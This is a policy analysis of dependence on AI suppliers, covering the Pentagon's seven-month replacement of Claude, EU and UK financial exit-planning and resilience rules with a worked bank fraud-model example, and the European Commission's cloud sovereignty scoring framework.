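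Open-weight models also carry a political risk. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in July 2026. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others publicly defended open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued against them in Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore prefer a stored copy to one accessed through somebody else's service. Even so, an organisation's own government could make it illegal to use the stored copy. For example, a British hospital running Kimi K3 on its own computers would be well protected against an order from the US or Chinese government, but not against one from the British government.

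## The Pentagon's replacement of Claude, March to October 2026

The US Department of Defense had used Anthropic's Claude for well over a year when it decided in early 2026 to remove it. Its staff had therefore had time to build Claude into their work, which Fable 5's customers could hardly have done in their three days with that model. This time the customer made the decision, and it kept Claude running while it moved to new models. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the move.

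### How Claude became embedded

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. One of these was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to speed up intelligence analysis and targeting.

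The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects. Claude then became the first AI model approved for classified military networks, as Military Times reported. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

Because Claude was first, it had no approved rival on those networks for a while. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said that being "solely reliant on one model" had been a mistake, whether or not there was a dispute, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). He reasoned that any single supplier might fall behind the others.

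Maven contained many prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, two people familiar with the system told Reuters. Pentagon programmers also used Claude Code to write software. Other staff created agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to sift through large amounts of data.

### The dispute and the lawsuits

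In autumn 2025, while negotiating wider use of Claude, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance AI makes possible. According to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026), the Pentagon's position was that once the military buys a tool, it has its own standards and procedures for deciding how to use it.

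On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The same day Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that lets the government exclude a supplier from defence contracts. Formal designations followed in early March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

The courts disagreed. On 27 August, the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed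 the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, and the Pentagon can continue to exclude Claude until it does.

The lawsuits also showed how much control the Pentagon had over the model. Anthropic's limits on Claude Gov existed only in the contract. The company could not enforce them technically, see how the Pentagon used the model, or access a copy already running on a national security system. The government eventually dropped its claim to the contrary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court still saw a risk, because Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply altered updates.

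So the Pentagon had far more sovereign control over its copy of Claude than Fable 5's customers had over theirs. Anthropic could not have switched it off overnight, but the Pentagon still needed about seven months to replace it.

### Three deadlines

Reports give different deadlines for the removal because the Pentagon set three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traces them to one announcement and two memos from the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies.

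| Order | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | Six months | 27 August |
| Davies' first memo, 6 March | 180 days | 2 September |
| Davies' second memo, 2 April | 180 days | 29 September |

The second memo was almost identical to the first, except that it no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. In practice, it mainly reset the deadline.

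The first memo also allowed exemptions beyond the deadline "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", for work critical to national security operations, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Only Davies could grant them. CBS News reported that commanders would have to remove Claude from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, so critical work was a sizeable category. It is unclear how many exemptions she granted, if any.

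Passing the order down took much of the 180 days. The Air Force issued its own version on 21 May, seven weeks after the second memo. The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors on 9 July, 98 days into that period. It asked them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them all by 1 September, which left 54 days. Some contractors had heard earlier, but others may have had less than a third of the time the Pentagon nominally allowed.

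On 10 September, after the first two deadlines had passed, Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. In October a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" (MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). The statement gives no completion date, so it fits the third deadline but does not prove that the department met it. If the department switched over the last system on 29 September, the removal took 214 days, a month longer than Hegseth had first allowed.

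The Pentagon may not have stopped using Claude entirely. On 20 November a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered, "Not for sort of war activities", and also ruled out supply-chain work and the uses that Anthropic refuses, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer did not exclude other uses, perhaps including defensive cybersecurity. The California court noted in August that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

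### What people expected in March

Hegseth expected little trouble replacing Claude. At a meeting on 24 February he praised its "exquisite capabilities" but told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from. Three days later he ordered defence contractors to stop doing business with the company "effective immediately".

The people who had to carry out the change were less confident. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations against Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Military Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

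Events fell between these forecasts. In March an official said that staff were already doing some of Claude's tasks by hand, such as searching large datasets with Microsoft Excel. Other parts of the department stopped using Claude quickly. On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel said that the corps would not be using Claude in Maven, as Rozouvan and Barton (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. In September Michael said that Palantir had finished moving all the Maven work "months ago", so Maven, the system in which Claude was most deeply embedded according to public accounts, was apparently not among the last to move.

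Saunders' estimate looks too pessimistic, but it may have been right for the case he described. Suppose, with invented figures, that rebuilding the software takes three months, certifying it takes twelve and retraining staff takes one. Done one after another, these steps take sixteen months. The total falls to five if the replacement model is already approved and the rebuilt software needs only a one-month review.

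The Pentagon was closer to the second situation. By late February, Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to let the military use its Grok model on classified systems, and Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were available on unclassified ones. The department also controls much of its own certification process and could give priority to certifying replacements. How it approved them so quickly is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it did the same checks faster or did fewer of them.

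### "No operational impact"

In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael had told reporters in September that the transition had "been great".

Both men have a reason to say so, since Michael was the Pentagon's main negotiator in the dispute and Palantir sells customers the ability to switch between models. Neither is reported to have given measurements, such as how long an analysis took before and after the change or how many errors reviewers found.

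The claim of "no operational impact" can still be true in a narrow sense. Claude stayed in use during the war with Iran, even after the blacklisting, so military operations never had to go without a model. A planner might have noticed nothing on the day of the change. But the claim may leave out the disruption to the people who went back to Excel and the developers who lost their agents.

Excel also kept the work going only where the volume was manageable. Sankar said that planning a day's 1,000 strikes used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person using AI in Maven can now do it in four hours. At 40 hours a week, the old method took 4,000 hours of work, a thousand times as much. Sankar was promoting his company's product and may have exaggerated, but even if the true ratio were only 100, the military could not keep up its present pace by hand. It would have to plan fewer strikes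 or use another model. Being able to replace the model had become the only practical fallback for this kind of work.

### What the switching cost consisted of

Reports from inside the department allow a rough breakdown of the switching cost. Its parts behave differently, so an organisation that wants to reduce them has to address each one separately.

**Model quality.** In March, many users thought the alternatives were worse than Claude. One contractor called Claude "the best" and said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Michael claimed that by September Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. These opinions could all be accurate, because AI models can improve a lot in six months and users were comparing new OpenAI models with a Claude that the Pentagon was phasing out. If a replacement is worse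 at first, the gap tends to shrink without any effort by the customer, as long as several suppliers are competing at a similar level.

Quality also depends on the tools around the model. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, where staff could not build agents or connect the AI to their email. This suggests that a replacement can score as well as the old model in tests and still leave staff much less productive, though the comparison doesn't measure the loss from switching models.

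Palantir had to replace Claude inside Maven and rebuild parts of the software. Prompts refined for one model may produce different results in another, so someone has to retest each one. Users who had built their own agents faced the same work without Palantir's engineers, and some delayed the change because they were still creating workflows with Claude.

Tech Trenches, the blog of an engineer who builds AI search systems for clients, describes a harder version of the problem. Such a system uses a model to turn each document into a list of 1,536 numbers, then does the same to a user's question and looks for the documents whose numbers are closest. Another model's numbers are not comparable, even if it also produces 1,536 of them. If the customer changes the model and keeps the old lists, the search returns useless results without reporting an error. The customer has to process every document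 again and check the quality of the searches. The engineer put this at weeks of work and tens of thousands of dollars across dozens of clients, for a model that costs two cents per million tokens (fragments of words).

The public accounts don't show whether Maven stores data this way. But the example shows why a model's price is a poor guide to the cost of replacing it. It also shows how a team could finish switching models, see no error messages, and not realize for some time that something had gone wrong.

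The work of **certification** hardly depends on how good the new model is, because even a perfect replacement would need approval for classified networks. It is also the part of a switch that an organisation can most easily do in advance, by getting a second supplier approved while the first is still working. According to Sankar, the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

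The new suppliers could still share a risk. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's case. Their employers have not taken the same stand, but if staff pressure pushed them towards similar limits, the Pentagon could face the same problem with three suppliers at once. Open-weight models would then be the most useful part of its reserve.

**Users' habits.** An IT contractor told Military Times that the department's technical staff hated the order because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". People who have learned where one model tends to go wrong have to learn this again for its replacement, and until they do, they are less able to contest its outputs. Habit also slowed the move. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

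Contractors had to decide whether to commit fully to a new supplier or to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly. The second option costs more at first, but it was defensible because a court might have reversed the ban at any time. An organisation that leaves a supplier under a disputed order has reason to keep its old prompts and test results, if the order allows it.

Before contractors could remove Claude, they had to find out where they were using it. Software companies often build on one another's products, so a contractor may use an application without knowing that it sends requests to Anthropic. If contractors had already made an inventory, they would have spent less of the summer searching.

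The total cost of the migration is unknown, and nobody has reported adding it up. The $200 million ceiling on Anthropic's contract can't be used to estimate it, because most of the parts above are labour by Pentagon staff, Palantir and hundreds of other contractors.

### Decision sovereignty

The dispute prompted a proposal for designing military systems so that no supplier becomes this hard to remove. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) defines *decision sovereignty* as a state's ability to keep control over six elements of an AI-supported decision. The last column below applies this list to Claude at the Pentagon, using facts from the lawsuits and Michael's remarks.

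| Control over | What it means | The Pentagon's position with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | Its own, apart from the two barred uses |
| Routing | Which model, fallback or reviewer handles a task | Weak while it relied on one model |
| Versions | When to upgrade, freeze or go back | Shared: Anthropic made new versions but could not reach deployed ones |
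| Constraints | What the system refuses and when it refers a case upwards | Shared: Anthropic set limits by contract and through training |
| Audit | Records of what the system did and why | Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's use, but the model's reasoning was opaque to both |
| Action | Final approval | Its own |

Wei and Shu propose treating models as replaceable parts. One or more commercial models analyse the data and return their results in a standard format. State-owned software assigns tasks to the models, applies the state's rules, records everything and sends the results to a person for approval. No model can trigger an action by itself. If a supplier withdraws, the state connects another model to the same software or continues in a reduced mode planned beforehand. Wei and Shu suggest that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew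 its service or failed certification.

This is sensible, and it would have helped with the most laborious part of the switch. Palantir would have had less to rebuild if Maven's rules and records had all been kept outside Claude. It would have helped less with the rest. Models that are easy to exchange because they share a standard format can still behave differently, so the new one needs testing and certification. Software also cannot remove a limit set by a contract. A customer with a ready alternative can refuse a supplier's terms more easily, but it still needs some supplier that will accept the customer's terms.

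The design also has a drawback that Wei and Shu hardly discuss. If every model must work through the same interface, users can't take full advantage of what only one of them does well. The Pentagon's staff became dependent on Claude largely because they used its particular strengths, such as writing code and running agents. If Claude had been strictly interchangeable with other models, it might have been easier to remove partly because it would have been less useful.

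The layer can become a dependency too. Wei and Shu want the state to own it, but in Maven, Palantir appears to fill much of that role, and it stayed in place throughout. The Pentagon has shown that it can replace the model inside Palantir's software, but not that it can replace Palantir, which would probably be much harder.

Wei and Shu describe their argument as conceptual and report no experiment. They also withhold the internal methods of their system, the "Energetic Paradigm", as trade secrets, so other researchers can assess the general idea but not that system. A military could run a simple trial by building the same planning exercise twice, once directly around a single model and once with a separate control layer. It could then withdraw the model without warning and compare each team's recovery time and number of mistakes.

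### Leaving Palantir itself

A British ministry has done what the Pentagon did not attempt, though on a much smaller scale. In March 2022 the government launched Homes for Ukraine, which matched refugees with people willing to house them, and Palantir offered to run the data system for free. The figures here come from Tech Trenches, which is critical of dependence on suppliers, not from official accounts.

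| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | Palantir's system goes live within nine days, free of charge |
| Six months later | The ministry signs a £4.5 million contract without a tender |
| Afterwards | It renews for £5.5 million |
| By September 2025 | An in-house replacement is running |

The replacement reportedly saves millions of pounds a year. The government's chief commercial officer had complained to Palantir about its offering free or nearly free services to "gain a commercial foothold". The sequence resembles the period of low prices in Lambiotte's model, although here data and working routines probably built up around the software more than skills were lost.

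Tech Trenches contrasts the nine days the British ministry took to adopt the system with the three and a half years it took to leave it. That exaggerates the difficulty of leaving, because the ministry was not trying to leave for all of that time. A fair measure would run from the decision to leave until the old system was switched off, as the Pentagon's 214 days roughly do. The British exit may have been much quicker by that measure, but the ministry also had to build a complete system rather than change one part of it.

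Palantir says the exit proves there was no lock-in, but according to the blog, the ministry renewed the contract because leaving looked riskier than staying. The ministry got a working service for the £5.5 million, but a customer that renews to avoid the risk of leaving has already lost some of its ability to replace the system, even if it later regains it.

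## Bank rules on exit plans and continuity

The Pentagon relied on one AI model for classified work and found out only afterwards how long replacing it would take. Financial supervisors in the EU and Britain require banks to plan in advance how they would leave an important supplier, and to test whether they can keep operating, because when a bank's payments stop, it harms people who never chose the bank's suppliers. The rules apply to every kind of technology and cover AI because it is software.

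A legal duty also means that no bank loses business by paying for a fallback, because its rivals have to pay for one too. It is harder for the law to ensure that the fallback works.

### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers information and communication technology (ICT), has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. Its text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

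Banks have to start with an inventory. Under Article 8, they must document which business functions depend on technology, map the critical systems and the links between them, and identify every process that relies on an outside supplier. Article 28(3) also requires them to keep a register of all contracts for ICT services, which supervisors can ask to see. Combining the registers shows which suppliers the whole sector depends on, which no single bank can see. The three European supervisory authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, did this in 2025, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains.

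Article 28(8) requires a bank to have an exit strategy for services that support a "critical or important" function. The bank must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business or harming its clients. It must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house. It must also test the plan "sufficiently", and how much testing is enough depends on the bank's size and risk.

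The rules give weaker protection to the ability to operate without the system. Under Article 11, banks must test their continuity plans at least once a year, and larger ones must practise switching to back-up systems. But the back-up can be another machine, so a bank can comply without employing anyone who could do the work unaided.

Article 30 sets minimum terms for contracts. For critical functions, the bank gets the right to inspect the supplier and copy relevant documents, a right the Post Office could have used against Fujitsu. The supplier must also give notice of anything that might materially affect its service, and keep providing the service for a transition period while the bank moves. This last term works only if the supplier can continue, and Anthropic could not legally have done so for Fable 5 in June 2026.

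The European authorities can also designate a supplier as critical to the whole sector and oversee it directly. Under Article 31, they consider how many important firms rely on the supplier and how hard it would be to replace. Once they have designated it, they can inspect it and make recommendations, for instance on customers' ability to move their data and applications elsewhere.

The penalties are modest. A supplier that refuses to provide information or allow an inspection can be fined up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover per day, for at most six months. The most it could pay is about 1.8 days' turnover, or 0.5% of a year's. A supplier can also be fined for refusing to report what it has done about a recommendation, but not for refusing to follow the recommendation.

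### Important services and impact tolerances in Britain

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) summarises the rules of two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England. A firm must first identify the *important business services* it provides to customers, such as making payments, and set an *impact tolerance* for each, meaning the longest or most extensive disruption it may allow. It must then map the people, systems and suppliers that each service needs, and show that it can stay within the tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios. Firms had until 2025 to meet this last duty.

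A firm sets an impact tolerance by assuming that a system has already failed and working out how long customers can wait. The tolerance does not depend on how reliable the system is, so it is a good defence against cutting a fallback just because the main system has become more accurate.

The PRA's 2021 supervisory statement on outsourcing, SS2/21, also distinguishes two kinds of exit. In a planned exit, the firm leaves for commercial or strategic reasons and largely sets its own timetable. In a stressed exit, it must leave because the supplier has failed or become insolvent. The Pentagon had seven months with Claude still running, which was closer to a planned exit, while Fable 5's customers faced something like a stressed one.

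A bank's plan for a planned exit may be useless in a stressed one, because the old supplier may be unable to help and its other customers may want the same replacement. Suppose a supplier serving 30 banks fails and they all move to its only rival, which already serves ten banks of the same size. The rival's workload would quadruple. Each bank's plan could work if that bank moved alone, yet fail when all 30 move at once.

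This is part of the case for Britain's critical third parties regime, which came into force on 1 January 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026). The Treasury designates suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, and the Bank of England, PRA and FCA oversee them jointly. Designated suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026). The Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026) states that firms remain responsible for their own checks on suppliers and their own contingency planning, even when a supplier is designated.

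### A fraud model under both regimes

Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, and an outside supplier's AI model scores each one for signs of fraud. The bank holds the 5,000 most suspicious payments for 50 analysts, who can each review 100 a day. The model runs on the supplier's computers.

| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Where the bank starts | The contract and the function it supports | The service that customers use, here making payments |
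| What it maps | The model, the systems connected to it, the supplier and any important subcontractors | Everything that payments depend on, including the model |
| What it tests | The continuity plan every year, and the exit plan periodically | Whether payments stay within the impact tolerance if the model is lost |
| What it documents | The register entry, contract terms, alternatives and transition plan | The tolerance, the map, the test results, and plans for planned and stressed exits |

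Under DORA, the bank first has to decide whether the model supports a critical or important function, because it needs an exit strategy only if the model does. A supervisor would probably check this decision first, and the bank would find it hard to defend deciding that a model that can delay customers' payments does not support such a function.

The bank then has to work out what happens if the model stops. Suppose criminals attempt 500 frauds a day, averaging £400 each, and the analysts recognise every fraud they review. The bank has kept the simple rules it used before the model, such as holding large payments to new recipients.

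| | Payments held | Analysts needed | Frauds stopped | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model working | 5,000 | 50 | 400 | £40,000 |
| Rules, present staff | 5,000 | 50 | 150 | £140,000 |
| Rules, more staff | 20,000 | 200 | 300 | £80,000 |
| No checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | £200,000 |

With its present staff, the bank loses an extra £100,000 for each day without the model. Another 150 analysts would reduce that loss by £60,000 a day. But at £200 a day each for 250 working days, they would cost £7.5 million a year, so keeping them would be worthwhile only if the model was down for more than 125 days a year. Relying on the present staff is therefore the sensible fallback, and neither regime requires the best possible one.

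Payments continue in every row of the table, so if the bank sets its impact tolerance for payments at 24 hours' interruption, it stays within that limit even with no fraud checks. A careful supervisor would also ask for a limit on fraud losses.

Leaving the supplier for good is harder because, although DORA entitles the bank to get its data back, the supplier normally keeps the model. If the supplier trained it on payments from many banks, one bank's records may be too few to build an equally good replacement in-house. A second supplier may be a better alternative, unless it runs on the same cloud service as the first. Article 29 requires the bank to consider its reliance on closely connected suppliers and the risks of subcontracting.

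A supervisor reading the plan would want to know when the bank last ran a full day's payments on the rules alone and how much fraud got through. The supervisor would probably also ask who has updated the rules since the bank adopted the model, whether the second supplier has ever scored this bank's payments, and who may switch the model off overnight. The bank would also have to explain how it would notice if the model kept running but got worse.

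The rules offer little to a customer whose payment the model wrongly blocks. That customer has to rely on the bank's complaints procedure and data protection law.

### What supervisors have said about AI

About three quarters of British financial firms were using AI by November 2024, according to a Bank of England and FCA survey that Shelby cites. In April 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee said that reliance on a few suppliers of models and infrastructure could put the whole financial system at risk. In January 2026 the FCA began a long-term review of AI in retail finance that raised the same concern. The same month, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate critical AI and cloud providers, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026).

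The best-known British statement of 2026 is about hacking by the most advanced AI models rather than exit plans or continuity. The Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury published it jointly on 15 May (available on the FCA's website). The three authorities warned that these models are already better at hacking than a skilled person, and do it faster and more cheaply. They also said that boards should understand the risk and firms should fix software vulnerabilities faster. The section on suppliers is about weaknesses that attackers could exploit. The authorities said in a footnote that they did not intend to set new expectations.

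Shelby counts this statement among the signs that British authorities are closing the gap he describes. He reads too much into it, since a bank could follow all of the advice and still have no plan for losing its fraud model. The advice could also add to banks' dependence on AI, because the authorities suggested that firms consider AI-enabled defences to match the speed of AI-driven attacks, and such defences would have no adequate manual fallback.

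Regulators have so far designated mostly cloud and data companies. The EU's first list, in November 2025, had 19 suppliers, including cloud, data centre and network companies and makers of specialised financial technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). Britain designated four cloud providers from 13 July 2026: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reported that five more firms followed on 17 November. One of them, the payments company Form3, told Wraight that it runs its services on several clouds.

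None of the nine is primarily an AI developer, and neither is any company on the EU's list. Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reported on 2 December 2026 that Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight under DORA, thought AI companies were likely to meet the list's criteria in future. He said they were interested in joining but gave no timetable. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI company on the list "sooner rather than later".

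Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to AI models through their clouds, so some AI may already come under oversight indirectly. But British oversight covers only a supplier's systemic services to the financial sector, according to the Treasury's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Supervising the cloud would not have kept Fable 5 available, because the government's order applied to the model wherever it ran.

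Designation does not prevent ordinary outages either. Reuters reported that a Google Cloud failure affected several European financial firms for hours in October 2026, and that Microsoft had a 24-hour outage in November. Both companies were already on the EU's list. Two outages are too few to judge the regime, but they show why a bank still needs its own fallback.

### Do exit plans work?

Outsiders have difficulty judging whether banks' exit plans would work, because DORA makes banks test the plans but not publish the results. The public figures are mostly about incidents. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) covers the first annual report under the regime. If suppliers cause a third of failures, changing supplier would not fix the other two thirds. Exit plans can still be useful, because a failure that forces a bank to leave a supplier could do great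 damage even if it is rare.

In April 2018, after years of preparation, the British bank TSB moved its customers from the systems of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. The data transferred safely, but the platform began to fail immediately. Up to 1.9 million customers could not use their accounts online, and TSB did not return to normal until December. In 2022 the FCA and PRA fined it £48.65 million for failing to properly manage the move and the supplier of the new platform. This exit was planned, the old system still worked, and no AI was involved. A stressed exit would allow much less time for preparation.

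The TSB case suggests that a test has to cover both the transfer of data and the new system running under its full load. Paper exercises are much weaker evidence that a plan will work. If managers meet once a year and agree that they would move to a second supplier within 30 days, they have tested little more than whether the plan makes sense to them.

A fraud model should be easier to test than a banking platform. The bank can send the same payments to a second supplier and record its scores without acting on them. Even scoring one payment in ten for a month would cover three million payments. This test would show how much fraud the second model misses and whether it can handle the bank's data, but not whether it could take on the full load overnight.

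### The AI resilience gap

In July 2026, Jonathan Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, argued that these rules fit outages much better than the way AI tends to fail. Firms must follow two sets of rules. One set, which includes the EU's AI Act, covers whether a system is accurate, fair and well documented. The other, which includes DORA and the British rules, covers whether the service survives when the system fails. Shelby says different departments usually handle the two, so a bank may check a model thoroughly for bias but never list it among the systems its payments depend on. This is plausible, but he offers no survey of banks to support it.

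His central concern is *silent degradation*. A model can get worse because its supplier has changed it or because the cases it handles have changed. It still answers on time and in the right format, so outage monitors show no fault.

In the fraud example, suppose the supplier updates the model and it now stops 325 frauds a day instead of 400. The bank would lose an extra £30,000 a day. If nobody noticed for 90 days, it would lose £2.7 million, as much as in 27 separate days with no model at all. The crisis team would meet within minutes if the model were down for a day, but the decline would not breach any tolerance that the bank measures in hours.

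The bank could detect a changed model by running the same 1,000 past frauds through it every night. An unchanged model should give nearly the same scores each time, so the bank would notice a sudden drop by morning. But testing on past frauds cannot reveal whether the model misses new kinds of fraud. Checking a random sample of the payments that the model lets through would help little, because only about one in 10,000 is fraudulent and an analyst would need 100 days to find one. The bank learns of new methods mainly from customers' complaints, which may come weeks later.

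Shelby somewhat overstates the gap in the law. Article 28(8) of DORA lists "a deterioration of the quality" of a service among the risks that an exit strategy must cover, and Article 30 requires precise performance targets in contracts for critical functions. His own summary of the British rules defines an impact tolerance by the duration *or extent* of disruption, which would allow a limit on errors. But the rules don't set a figure for how bad a model's answers can get before the bank must treat the model as failed. Banks could set one now, but a supervisor who looks mainly for outages may never ask for it.

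He proposes that firms close the gap in five steps, using their existing procedures. They would first list every AI component that each important service relies on, including those hidden inside purchased products. They would then rate each component by how critical it is and how easily they could do without it. A critical component with no fallback would go in the top tier. The fraud model would go in the second tier as long as the bank kept its rules in working order, and would move to the top tier if the bank scrapped them. Shelby gives almost the same example, of a bank that replaces its transaction-monitoring rules with a model and may still need to maintain a set of rules.

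The third step is to extend impact tolerances to correctness and set a threshold at which the firm switches to its fallback. The fourth is to resource the fallback, because, as Shelby writes, "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". If the plan says that people will take over, the firm has to employ enough of them, keep them competent and let them practise. He also warns that a bank with an AI assistant for customers may be tempted to shrink its call centre until it could no longer cope without the assistant. The last step is to add up everything that depends on the same supplier, since several minor uses can amount to a major exposure.

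The fourth step is the most valuable because it would expose fallbacks that exist only on paper, but it is also the one managers will most want to skip. The ratings are easier to manipulate, because a manager can move a component out of the top tier without changing anything else by calling it "degradable", Shelby's word for one that the firm could replace with a reduced or manual service. The rating should therefore depend on a recent test.

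Shelby acknowledges several limits to his method. His ratings are qualitative, and he has not worked out how to measure the time and effort of replacing a component. A single firm using it cannot see how many others depend on the same supplier. He deals only briefly with attacks that use AI, and he wrote the method for Britain and the EU. He illustrates it with invented cases and has not tried it at a bank, so it is unclear how much work it would take or how many hidden weaknesses it would find.

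He also accepts that monitoring is much harder when a firm reaches a model through an outside interface, because the firm cannot see inside the model and the supplier may change the version without notice. British authorities are working on how to divide responsibility between suppliers and users. Meanwhile, a bank can ask for contract terms that require notice of every new version and let it stay on the old one for, say, 90 days while it tests the replacement. A specialist fraud supplier would probably agree to this for a large customer, but a company that sells the same general-purpose model to millions of users has much less reason to agree.

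## The European Commission's sovereignty score for cloud purchases

A large public buyer has more bargaining power than a single bank and can choose suppliers partly by how much control they leave it. In October 2025 the European Commission invited bids to supply the EU's institutions and agencies with cloud services, meaning computing, storage and software that run on a supplier's machines. It wrote the Cloud Sovereignty Framework to compare the bidders. AI is only a small part of the framework, but many organisations get their AI models through the same clouds.

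### Eight objectives and five levels

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) divides sovereignty into eight objectives and gives each a weight.

| Objective | Main considerations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Where owners and decision-makers are, and whether the service could survive a vendor's withdrawal | 15% |
| Legal | Exposure to foreign laws and trade restrictions | 10% |
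| Data and AI | Who holds the encryption keys, where the data is, who develops the AI models | 10% |
| Operational | Whether people in the EU can run the service, and how easily customers can leave | 15% |
| Supply chain | Where the hardware and software come from | 20% |
| Technology | Open standards, open-source software, documentation | 15% |
| Security and compliance | Certificates, security teams in the EU, independent audits | 10% |
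| Environmental | Energy, carbon emissions, reuse of equipment | 5% |

For each objective, the Commission gives the bidder a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level, or SEAL:

- SEAL-0: parties outside the EU have exclusive control, under foreign law.
- SEAL-1: EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce, and outside parties still have exclusive control.
- SEAL-2: EU law is enforceable, but the service still depends on outside parties in important ways.
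- SEAL-3: outside parties have only marginal control.
- SEAL-4: the EU has complete control, with no critical dependence on anyone outside it.

The tender documents set a minimum level for each objective, and the Commission rejects a bid that misses any of them. It also calculates a sovereignty score by adding up, over the eight objectives,

(points earned ÷ maximum points) × weight.

A bidder that scores 30 of 40 possible points for its supply chain, for example, gets 0.75 × 20% = 15% from that objective. The total across objectives is one part of the bid's quality mark.

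Bidders' answers to the same 43 questions determined both their levels and their score, according to the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* (June 2026). Nine questions were only about the companies involved. Bidders had to answer another 19 separately for each technical layer, such as storage or networking, so that a foreign dependency in any one layer would be noticed. Each possible answer carries points and a level, and a bidder's overall level is its lowest level on any objective.

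### How the average and the minimum can disagree

Suppose two companies bid. Atlas is the European subsidiary of an American company. It has excellent engineers, open and well-documented software and efficient data centres. But its parent must obey American orders, so Atlas reaches only SEAL-1 on the legal objective. Linden is a smaller, European-owned company with weaker technology. The points below are percentages of the maximum.

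| Objective (weight) | Atlas: points | Atlas: level | Linden: points | Linden: level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic (15%) | 50 | 2 | 90 | 3 |
| Legal (10%) | 20 | 1 | 90 | 3 |
| Data and AI (10%) | 80 | 2 | 80 | 2 |
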